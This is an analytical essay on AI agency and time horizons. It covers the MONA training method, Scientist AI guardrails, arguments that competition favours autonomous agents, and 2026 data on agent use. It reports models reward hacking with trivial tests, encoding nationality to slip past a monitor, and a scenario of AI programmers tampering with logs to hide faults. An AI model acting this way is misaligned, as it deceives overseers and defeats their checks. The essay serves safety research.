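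No one can check a business plan as conclusively as a multiplication. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of the plans that would work and 1% of those that wouldn't. If only one proposed plan in 1,000 would work, about 9% of the accepted plans will work. If one in ten would work, about 91% of the accepted plans will. An imperfect checker is therefore useful mainly when the system proposing the plans is already good and isn't searching for plans that exploit the checker's mistakes.

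### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains an agent on one step at a time while an overseer thinks about the future. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

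Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its return, the discounted total of its rewards. MONA replaces this total with two terms that both concern the current action, a, in the current state of the environment, s:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This amounts to setting γ to 0 and adding the overseer's estimate to the reward. The training horizon is one step, although the agent may carry out a plan of many steps. Training never credits an action with later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by using one step to make cheating easier at the next.

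One experiment tested this on programming problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This rating counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. If thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the code passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the code passes them all, the totals are 0.69 and 1.08, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA uses only the test rating at the first step, so it compares 0.9 with 0.8 and favours the thorough tests.

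In the experiment, the model given ordinary training learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its code did badly on high-quality tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model had a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

The overseer must prefer the honest first step, even if it can't detect the hack. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) objected that short, easy tests might be the simplest to write. Lindner replied that the rater probably had some bias toward comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that this bias was probably the main reason the MONA-trained model avoided trivial tests. The team had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. Lindner thought the biased rater was a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but finds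 trivial ones odd.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the application. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its wording. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

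The Camera Dropbox experiment used a small grid world with longer episodes. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera. It gains 1 each time it scores and loses 0.01 for each step, so with a limit of 50 steps, scoring twice earns at least 1.5, while the intended solution earns less than 1. Agents trained only one step ahead, with an accurate forecast from the overseer, didn't block the camera, but agents trained with a long enough horizon did. When the forecasts were less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon that worked without leading them to block the camera.

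These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to cheat, but little evidence of how well it would train an agent for a project lasting months. Both language-model experiments had only two steps. In the programming experiment, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it much.

### How the overseer's foresight limits performance

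An agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer, but the overseer's foresight limits by how much. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if each action's approval score equals the value of taking that action and then acting optimally. If the scores instead equal the value of taking the action and then continuing as some expert would, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert.

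Suppose one action creates an opportunity worth 100 to someone who knows how to use it, but only 2 to the expert. Another action is worth 10 to anyone. If each action's score is based on what the expert would get by continuing from there, the second action scores higher, so the agent never learns to take the first. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. They think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. The method excludes strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

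An overseer could get better forecasts by watching what happens after each action, but this brings back the problem MONA is meant to solve. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed model finish the task and used the quality of its decision as the approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed model detected it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This restriction is a serious handicap in business or research, where people often discover which plans work only by trying them.

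*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, tried to replace the ideal overseer with a learned one. It trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval score.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Episodes with hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
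| MONA with an ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that MONA's developers released, and the third from a small pilot by Heath. With the learned overseer, the agent did not hack, but it usually failed at the task. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible, since the pilot run had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original runs. An agent that has barely learned anything may not have learned to hack either, so the zero in the third row is weak evidence of safety. This overseer also had a classifier for recognising hacking, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when nobody can recognise it.

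Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, also objects that an overseer can be wrong about the future she imagines, an argument Filan put to Lindner. Suppose an AI is writing a book and the overseer reads the first paragraph. She may approve it because she expects the book to sell well, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the start of a harmful long-range plan, even though it optimises only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this point. They show that MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards, but not its incentive to manipulate the approval it gets for the current action.

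### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with no agent at all, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. So far it is only a research plan.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both parts keep track of uncertainty. For example, if two theories fit the data equally well, the system should give weight to both instead of confidently choosing one.

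Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictions are enough to design experiments. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. The first predicts a 90% chance that a test will be positive, and the second predicts 10%. A positive result would raise the first theory's probability from 50% to 90%. If the theories predicted 55% and 45% for another test, a positive result would raise it only to 55%. A researcher can therefore see that the first test is more informative, and the system that supplied the predictions doesn't need the goal of curing the disease.

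Besides helping scientists, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action causes various harms and block it if the risk is too high. A Scientist AI could also help researchers build more capable AI safely.

A guardrail for a long-horizon agent needs a very strict limit on the risk of each action. If it allows a 0.1% risk of serious harm per action, and these risks are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of causing such harm. Keeping the total risk below 1% requires a limit of about one in 100,000 per action. The guardrail must also detect when harmless-looking actions add up to a harmful plan, so it has to predict consequences at least as far ahead as the agent plans.

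Predictions can affect the world, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. A system that learned to exploit this would have influence and perhaps a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. They would also ask the system to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. They expect more computing power to make the system safer and more accurate, because the training objective has a single best solution and extra computation would bring the system closer to it. This depends on the objective being right and on training approaching that solution, and neither is certain for a system of this size.

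### A predictor in a loop

A simple program could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. At each step, the program would query the AI for the available action most likely to make a company worth $1 trillion in twenty years, then carry out that action. The AI and the program would together pursue a twenty-year goal, like a language model and the program that keeps prompting it.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that a planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. Carlsmith agrees that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term optimiser. But he argues that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that a system people can misuse is different from one with harmful goals of its own. A system that answers questions honestly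 doesn't start running itself in a loop, or object when someone stops the loop.

This reply explains where the danger comes from, but not how much influence the combination would have. If the predictor is good enough, the loop could plan as well as an agent with the same goal built in. Someone who wants such an agent can make one from short-horizon parts, so preventing this would require controlling who uses the predictor and how.

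### Plans that people cannot judge

A person can take the program's place in the loop. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. She asks an AI for a plan and then for further steps as circumstances change. The AI's only goal is the reward she gives for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If she can recognise good steps that she couldn't have thought of herself, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. A short-horizon AI would then help her reach a long-range goal she couldn't reach on her own.

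However, she may not be able to recognise good steps. Yudkowsky's preferred example of a task that AI safety may require is building nanotechnology that people can steer, and the designs might be too complicated for anyone to evaluate. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but gives it less weight than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He argues that even if people can't do a long-range task, it doesn't follow that the task needs an AI with dangerous long-term goals, because people can often judge work that they couldn't produce. He thinks they can judge much of AI safety research, including finding bugs, running short experiments and writing papers for people to review with AI help.

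Carlsmith also argues that a failure of judgment needn't lead to a takeover. If the AI can persuade the woman to reward plans that won't work, she gets plans that look good but fail. This is reassuring only if the AI's only goal is to produce plans that look good. He accepts that developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to be sure of that, and that training a long-horizon system directly may produce better results.

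Developers who want to train long-horizon agents also have a problem with tasks that nobody can judge, since they can't wait twenty years for each reward. Such an agent has an advantage only if training on shorter tasks gives it better judgment about the next twenty years than people have with AI advice. In that case, its owners would have to trust it blindly, just as the firm in Barak and Edelman's comparison would have to trust its AI chief executive.

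## Arguments that competition favours agents over tools

People who can get long-range results from short-horizon tools may still lose business to rivals who let AI systems act on their own. Competition could push developers toward longer tasks, open-ended objectives, or both. A company that wants a whole software project done without supervision has a reason to buy an agent that can complete longer tasks. It has a reason to give that agent an open-ended objective only if it also wants the agent to decide what to do after the project ends. Most arguments that competition favours agents concern longer tasks.

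### The slow human step

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a job takes 10 hours, and a machine can do 9 of them twenty times faster while a person still does the remaining hour. The machine needs 27 minutes, so the job takes 1 hour 27 minutes, a 6.9-fold gain. The gain can never exceed tenfold while the person does that hour, however fast the machine becomes. If the machine also did the person's part twenty times faster, the whole job would take 30 minutes.

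| Machine's speed relative to a person | Gain if the person keeps 1 hour in 10 | Gain with no person | Advantage of removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 20 times | 6.9-fold | 20-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 100 times | 9.2-fold | 100-fold | 10.9-fold |
| 1,000 times | 9.9-fold | 1,000-fold | 101-fold |

The pressure to remove human overseers grows as machines improve. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make decisions more than twice as fast. Gwern thinks a company may even accept an AI that is worse than a human in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

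A person working with an AI system may also stop adding much. In Gwern's account of advanced chess, human players at first chose most of the moves and used engines to catch blunders, but later picked from moves the engines suggested. From around 2007, they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including slips of the mouse. This is more direct evidence that human partners became a handicap than the lack of recent tournaments, which Barak and Edelman mention.

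The calculation is about the speed of a single job, which matters much more in trading than in most work. A firm that needs a hundred reports by Friday can hire more reviewers, so the hour of human review adds to its wage bill instead of limiting its output.

How often the person has to step in also matters. If a person spends one hour of a 1,000-hour project choosing its goals and a machine does the rest twenty times faster, the project takes about 51 hours. It would take 50 without the person, so involving her adds about 2%. Gwern's economic argument is therefore a strong reason to let agents work for long stretches without supervision, but a weak reason to let them choose the goals. That changes only if machines become far faster. At a thousand times human speed, the same project would take two hours with the person and one without her.

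### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, even at prediction. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever data people give it.

A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it tested random temperatures, it would probably need roughly a thousand tests or more before two landed close enough to the answer, one on each side. If it chose each test, it could start at 500 degrees, see whether the material fails, and halve the remaining range every time, which takes ten tests. Gwern cites a theoretical result of the same form, in which the number of examples needed grows only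 with the logarithm of the precision.

He also gives the example of AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because this let it explore positions that never appeared in those records. Experts also avoid the worst mistakes, so data collected from them contains few examples of what happens after one, and a tool trained on that data may fail badly outside routine use.

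However, Gwern uses "agent" very broadly in this argument. He counts attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others, as a kind of action, but a text predictor with attention has no direct effect on the outside world. The objective in the temperature search ends when the system finds the number, and a fixed program could run the search. Most of Gwern's examples are like this, so they support giving systems more choices during learning, but not giving them objectives with longer horizons. He also concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

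The argument is stronger where learning requires acting in the world. The proposed Scientist AI could tell researchers which experiment would be most informative, but if people have to run each one, they again limit the pace of research. A laboratory whose agent plans and runs experiments continuously could learn faster. Because some experiments only prepare for others, this gives laboratories a reason to use agents that take on longer tasks and plan further ahead, but the work can still end when the research question is answered.

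### An agent can do whatever a tool can

Gwern adds what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to act as a tool by only communicating, so it can use any strategy a tool can. The best agent must therefore do at least as well as the best tool.

The proof is sound for the best possible agent, but training may not find that agent. Gwern explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help and, where they do help, "a distant enough horizon to pay for the exploration". Suppose that testing a new method loses 2 units of value and has a 10% chance of success, and that success makes every later answer worth 1 unit more. On average, the test produces a net gain only if more than 20 answers remain. With ten left, an agent that runs it loses 1 unit on average. A perfect agent would know this and act as a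 tool, but an agent still learning when to explore might run the test anyway.

The horizon in this assumption is measured in uses, not time. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day passes the 20-answer mark in under half an hour. Developers can also do the exploration themselves, by testing methods before release and building the successful ones into the tool they sell.

The same reasoning extends to lookahead, since a system that can look a hundred steps ahead can also look one step ahead. It doesn't extend to the objective horizon, because a longer objective horizon changes how a system ranks its options, whereas extra actions give it more options. For example, someone who wants a good answer today can't get it from a system that optimises only for profit in ten years, unless the system predicts that a good answer will raise that profit.

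### Usefulness, technique and by-products

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build agentic planners with strategic awareness, meaning systems that carry out plans based on a model of the world and understand what gaining power would achieve. He puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning is a general way to get results in complex, unfamiliar situations that leave little room for trial and error, such as selling products, running experiments and winning elections or wars. Strategic awareness helps a system identify the available routes to its goal.

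His second reason is that many useful tasks come with little training data, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to train a general planner and then adapt it to each one. He compares this to a market for tables in which flammable wood is the cheapest material. Manufacturers then have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. His third reason is that planning may appear as a by-product of sophistication. Developers might train a system only to predict text, and it might learn to plan because planning improves its predictions, whether or not the developers notice.

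Carlsmith would be substantially comforted if AI systems that plan turned out not to be uniquely useful, and he lists reasons to expect developers to build other kinds. Some tasks and specialised systems may not need planning. Most AI systems in 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which he thought might indicate what would be economically important later. Developers may also hold back from building agents because of the risks, or because agents might have a moral status that tools lack.

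The evidence from 2021 is now weak, because developers have since built many agents. The arguments that rely on caution hold only if competitors are cautious too, and Carlsmith expects some not to be. The argument about specialisation still has supporters. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept for describing the future of AI and ask whether humans are truly general. But specialisation narrows a system's tasks without shortening its time horizon. For example, a company could build an AI that only manages a forest for the next eighty years.

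Carlsmith's argument from usefulness is stronger than Gwern's claim that agents learn better, because it concerns work that people already pay for. But planning in Carlsmith's sense can be limited to an assigned task, so his three reasons favour systems that plan ahead and take on longer tasks. They favour systems with open-ended objectives only where the work has no end.

*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, describes another route from tool to agent. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using the available resources, which include the tool itself. The post argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal." A critic replied that a tool with a limited instruction, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, would not recommend an agent that never stops. This objection is fair. The agent's horizon would match that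 of its user's goal, so someone with a one-week problem would get an agent with a one-week horizon. The user would also have to accept the plan, presumably because an agent was more useful than more advice, so this argument also depends on usefulness.

### Judging results over longer periods

In the process Christiano described, an AI programmer learns to hide faults for longer and longer. This process could lengthen an AI's objective horizon even if every customer wanted only short tasks, which distinguishes it from the other arguments. Competition matters at the first step, when a company decides how to train the programmer. The company can have reviewers read the code and the AI's explanations, or it can run the code and reward good results. Christiano expects competition to favour rewarding results, because running an engineer's code is an extremely useful way to test it, and even more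 useful when the engineer is better than the reviewers.

Rewarding results gives the AI a reason to tamper with the measurements, for example by altering logs or inventing user reports. Training on the cases discovered weeks later may only teach it to tamper in ways that stay hidden for longer. If problems then surface after a year, the company can repeat the fix with a longer period. Each round is a sensible response to a real fault, but it also favours systems that consider consequences further ahead. Christiano compares the result to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of what people wanted it to learn.

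He gave a 40% chance, which he called a wild guess, that tampering would become a significant problem soon enough to matter if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time. He thought small cases were likely but not a big deal.

Barak replied that a company would use separate AI systems to propose features, write code and test it, rather than train one AI to please its managers over the long run. Each system would be judged by a simple measure that people understand. For instance, the system proposing features would have to state how much faster a change would make a website respond. Barak would also separate training from deployment, so that an AI gets no reward for how its own code performs in use. This would block the first step in Christiano's argument, but the company could no longer use the code's performance to train the AI that wrote it.

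Christiano agreed that companies would divide the work. He compared them to people with no software expertise overseeing senior engineers who are building Amazon but care only about looking good that day. He thought people get good results from experts by building trust over long periods, not by settling technical arguments between them. If he is right, companies will want to judge AI systems on their long-run records for the same reason they judge people that way.

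The mechanism works only if three conditions all hold: rewarding results outperforms reviewing the work, tampering is common, and training produces better concealment instead of honesty. It is still the best argument here that competition could produce longer objective horizons, because it doesn't require anyone to want them.

### A large predictor with a small adapter

Barak replies to Gwern that tools and agents specialise instead of competing. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he observes that he is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. He thinks intelligence, like strength, can belong to a combination of person and machine. A person or an AI agent can use the abilities of a large model trained to predict text, even if the model is not an agent itself.

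He accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them and that a world restricted to tools would not get the same economic benefits. But he argues that the intelligence comes mainly from a predictor trained on fixed data. Such training allows trillions of small adjustments, which would be impossible if the system had to act and wait for a reward before each one. In 2023, he estimated that the predictor accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind a model such as GPT-3.5, with only a light "adapter" on top.

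That share has since fallen for models trained to reason at length. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computation used to train Olmo 3, a family of open models. The larger model's reasoning and ordinary chat versions share a base that took 1,120,912 processor-hours to train. Training the reasoning version from that base took another 96,561 hours, or 7.9% of its total, while the chat version took another 7,128 hours, or 0.6%. These figures cover only the final training runs. Including experiments and failed runs would increase the later stages' share, because they made up more than 91% of the computation at every later stage but 68.5% for pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text.

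So 99.9% is too high for this reasoning model, but prediction still accounts for most of the computation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* helps to explain why. It estimates that reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. A model may have to write a million tokens to complete a long task, and the resulting pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, so longer tasks provide even less information per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient.

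A component's share of the computation is a poor guide to how much it contributes to a system's ability, though. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came only from later training. If this is correct, a small adapter can make a predictor much more useful.

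The two kinds of training also seem to depend on each other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained small models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, reinforcement learning's best share rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew, because it helped only after the model had learned enough from pretraining. For larger models, further pretraining could bring more benefit. The study measured whether any of 16 attempts succeeded, which could miss improvements in how often the first attempt succeeds.

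These results support Barak's account of how developers build agents, but they don't undermine Gwern's economic argument. If a person and an AI agent can both use the same predictor, the main difference is who directs it, and the time the person takes again determines which is faster. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning gives models distant goals. Olmo 3's reasoning model made practice attempts that averaged over 10,000 tokens and never exceeded 32,768, and its reward came from checking the result.

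Barak argues that if many agents draw most of their intelligence from a predictor that others can also use, any one agent has less of an advantage over the rest, so a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent. He adds that such a world might not be safer. The argument weakens if a company keeps its best predictor to itself.

### What mistakes cost

Removing the person who checks an agent's work saves her time, but it also lets through the mistakes she would have caught. Suppose she spends an hour on each job, which costs the company $50, and an uncaught mistake costs $10,000. The company gains by removing her only if the agent makes such mistakes in fewer than 0.5% of jobs. If each mistake also drives away a customer worth $40,000, the limit falls to 0.1%.

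Liability determines how much of this cost the company bears. If it pays for only a tenth of a $10,000 mistake and the public bears the rest, it gains by removing her as long as the mistakes affect fewer than 5% of jobs. Participants in the discussion with Christiano disagreed about whether companies or the public would bear most of the harm. One compared using an untrustworthy AI to employing a dishonest worker or cutting corners in accounting, which companies already pay to prevent because they suffer the consequences. Another compared it to carbon emissions and the overuse of antibiotics, where each user benefits and the harm falls mostly on others. He expected companies to choose whatever removed the visible fault.

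Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. He also doubts that human review reliably prevents mistakes, because people who follow a machine's advice every day may lose the skill to check it. He cites indications that operational pressure was turning the human overseers of American military drones into rubber stamps. When this happens in a company, human review still slows its work but gives it little protection.

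Trust is a larger obstacle for systems with long-term objectives than for systems that do long tasks. A customer can test a finished program within days, even if a person would have needed months to write it. But an agent that loses $1 million this year to earn $3 million in five years may look just like a failing agent for most of that time. This is partly why Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would follow an AI chief executive blindly.

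### When an open-ended objective would pay

Some customers want results without an end point. Gwern writes that traders want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than excellent advice on which stock to buy. But an owner can also get a steady flow of money from an agent that works toward a new target each month. Setting each target takes little time compared with a month of work, so an agent that never needs a new one saves the owner little time.

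An open-ended objective helps more when early work must serve needs that nobody can specify yet. An agent with monthly sales targets may neglect a product that will take three years to develop. If the owner recognises the product's value, she can correct this by assigning the agent to work on it. The commercial case for an open-ended objective is therefore strongest where the agent is better than its owner at weighing this year's results against those of later years, and where she has good reason to believe this.

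Developers may still move toward longer horizons gradually. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that companies naturally build systems for the longest horizon that works at the time. If that horizon keeps lengthening, a policy of building only what is easy today offers no lasting protection. The commenter suggested that researchers instead choose a long task and try to solve it with only systems trained over shorter horizons.

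Barak answered that the most economical training horizon might long remain far shorter than a takeover would require, because training costs could rise quickly while the benefits level off. Suppose each doubling of the horizon adds $1 million in value, while the cost of training starts at $100,000 and doubles each time. The first four doublings are worthwhile, since the fourth adds $800,000 to the cost, but the fifth is not, since it adds $1.6 million. If training then becomes ten times cheaper, three more doublings become worthwhile, and the best horizon is eight times as long. Barak's limit therefore holds only while long-horizon training remains expensive, and developers have a strong incentive to make it cheaper.

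## What developers have built and customers have paid for

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on AI risk, cites his forecast and similar announcements by Microsoft, xAI and Google. It argues that developers make AI agentic because it makes business sense, and that longer tasks require more initiative. The record of what customers had bought by late 2026 mostly concerns task length and supervision, with very little about objective horizon.

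### What the revenue figures count

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the clearest view so far of an AI developer's income. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed it with US regulators on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that $13.1 billion of this came from customers who pay according to how much work Claude does. The rest came from fixed subscriptions.

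Usage fees are an imperfect measure of revenue from agents, because a company that runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude also pays them, and a programmer can use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a subscription instead. Usage fees fell from 83% of revenue in 2025 to 80% while agents spread, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing.

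PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and growing. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from April to June was $11.6 billion, or $46.4 billion a year at that rate. Claude Code would then account for about 5% of the total. The share from all agents is probably much higher, because PitchBook's figure may be older than the revenue figure and leaves out the agents that customers build for themselves.

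Agents can account for most usage fees even when most requests are ordinary chat, because they process far more text. Anthropic bills by the token, a unit of text. Suppose a chat question uses 2,000 tokens and an agent takes 50 steps of 20,000 tokens each, or a million in total. If only one request in 100 goes to an agent, agents still account for 83% of the tokens. Usage fees therefore give Anthropic a direct reason to sell longer tasks. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who says that agents completing more steps use more tokens per task and raise Anthropic's revenue.

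Spending per user is consistent with this. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the third quarter of 2026, business users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent up to $1,500, about twenty times as much. This overstates the typical difference because it compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average non-user, but few people would spend $1,500 a month just asking a chatbot questions.

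Customers don't want agents to run longer for its own sake, though. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Anthropic advertises Claude Opus 5.5 as having cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches has to run about 67% more tasks to spend as much as before. Anthropic accepts the lower revenue per task because a rival could otherwise offer the cheaper task, and because customers have so far responded by handing over more work.

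### How long agents run and how often people step in

The 2025 AI Agent Index uses public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 prominent agents, 24 of which launched or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. It also grades their autonomy on a scale up to level 5, where higher levels involve less human intervention. Chat agents reach levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser reach levels 4 and 5. Agents sold to businesses are at levels 1 and 2 while the customer is designing them, and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use. These grades describe the autonomy the products allow, which may be more than customers use. Only 23% of developers had replied to a request for corrections by the time of publication, and only four sent substantive comments.

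Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actual use across millions of interactions. For Claude Code, it measures how long each turn lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. A single task can take many turns, so these figures understate how long people work with the agent on one job.

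The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and that the rise came partly from growing trust and more ambitious assignments. That reading is reasonable, but Anthropic earns more when customers accept it. An agent that stops after a minute to ask which of two designs to use may be doing what the customer wants.

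People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They are more likely to let the agent work on its own and step in when something goes wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer the user a choice between approaches.

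Customers' own agents show the same pattern. Anthropic examined about a million tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message). People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on complex ones. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications from Anthropic's data, which does not include any human review that took place elsewhere.

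The pattern supports part of Gwern's argument about the slow human step. People are more likely to stop approving each step when a job has many of them. But they still direct the work, and most remain close by. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. All these data come from one company and end in early 2026, so they may miss longer runs since then. In tests that Anthropic disclosed later, its models worked for about 10 to 34 hours.

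### Whether the work pays off

McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating earnings did not rise. This is not what we would expect if agents gave early adopters as large an advantage as the competitive arguments suggest.

Earnings may be flat partly because firms still spend very little on agents. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that this spending was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. Even if every dollar spent returned three, the net gain would be under 0.2% of expenses, which few finance departments could detect. Flat earnings are therefore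 weak evidence that agents don't work, though they do count against the idea that firms without agents are already at a severe disadvantage.

Output is easier to count in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Amdahl's law could explain why releases rose less than coding activity. If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, releases come only 1.3 times as fast. The lack of a rise in downloads is harder to explain this way, and suggests that some of the extra releases were worth less to users than the earlier ones.

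Companies are still buying. Inc. Russia (2026) cites data from Jellyfish, which sells software for managing developers, showing spending on coding agents rising tenfold in 2026, to about 2% of all development costs. At that price, an agent only has to raise the value of a team's output by a little over 2% to pay for itself. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that existing customers' spending on Claude also rose about ninefold in a year. That is good evidence that they expect a benefit, but weaker evidence that they have had one, because firms also buy to keep up with competitors. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some have already cut back because of the cost.

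### Agents in the laboratories' own research

AI developers are also customers for their own agents, and may be the keenest ones. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (Rai, 2026, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data and automates safety audits, and engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. Given the findings on software releases, this does not imply 45 times as much progress.

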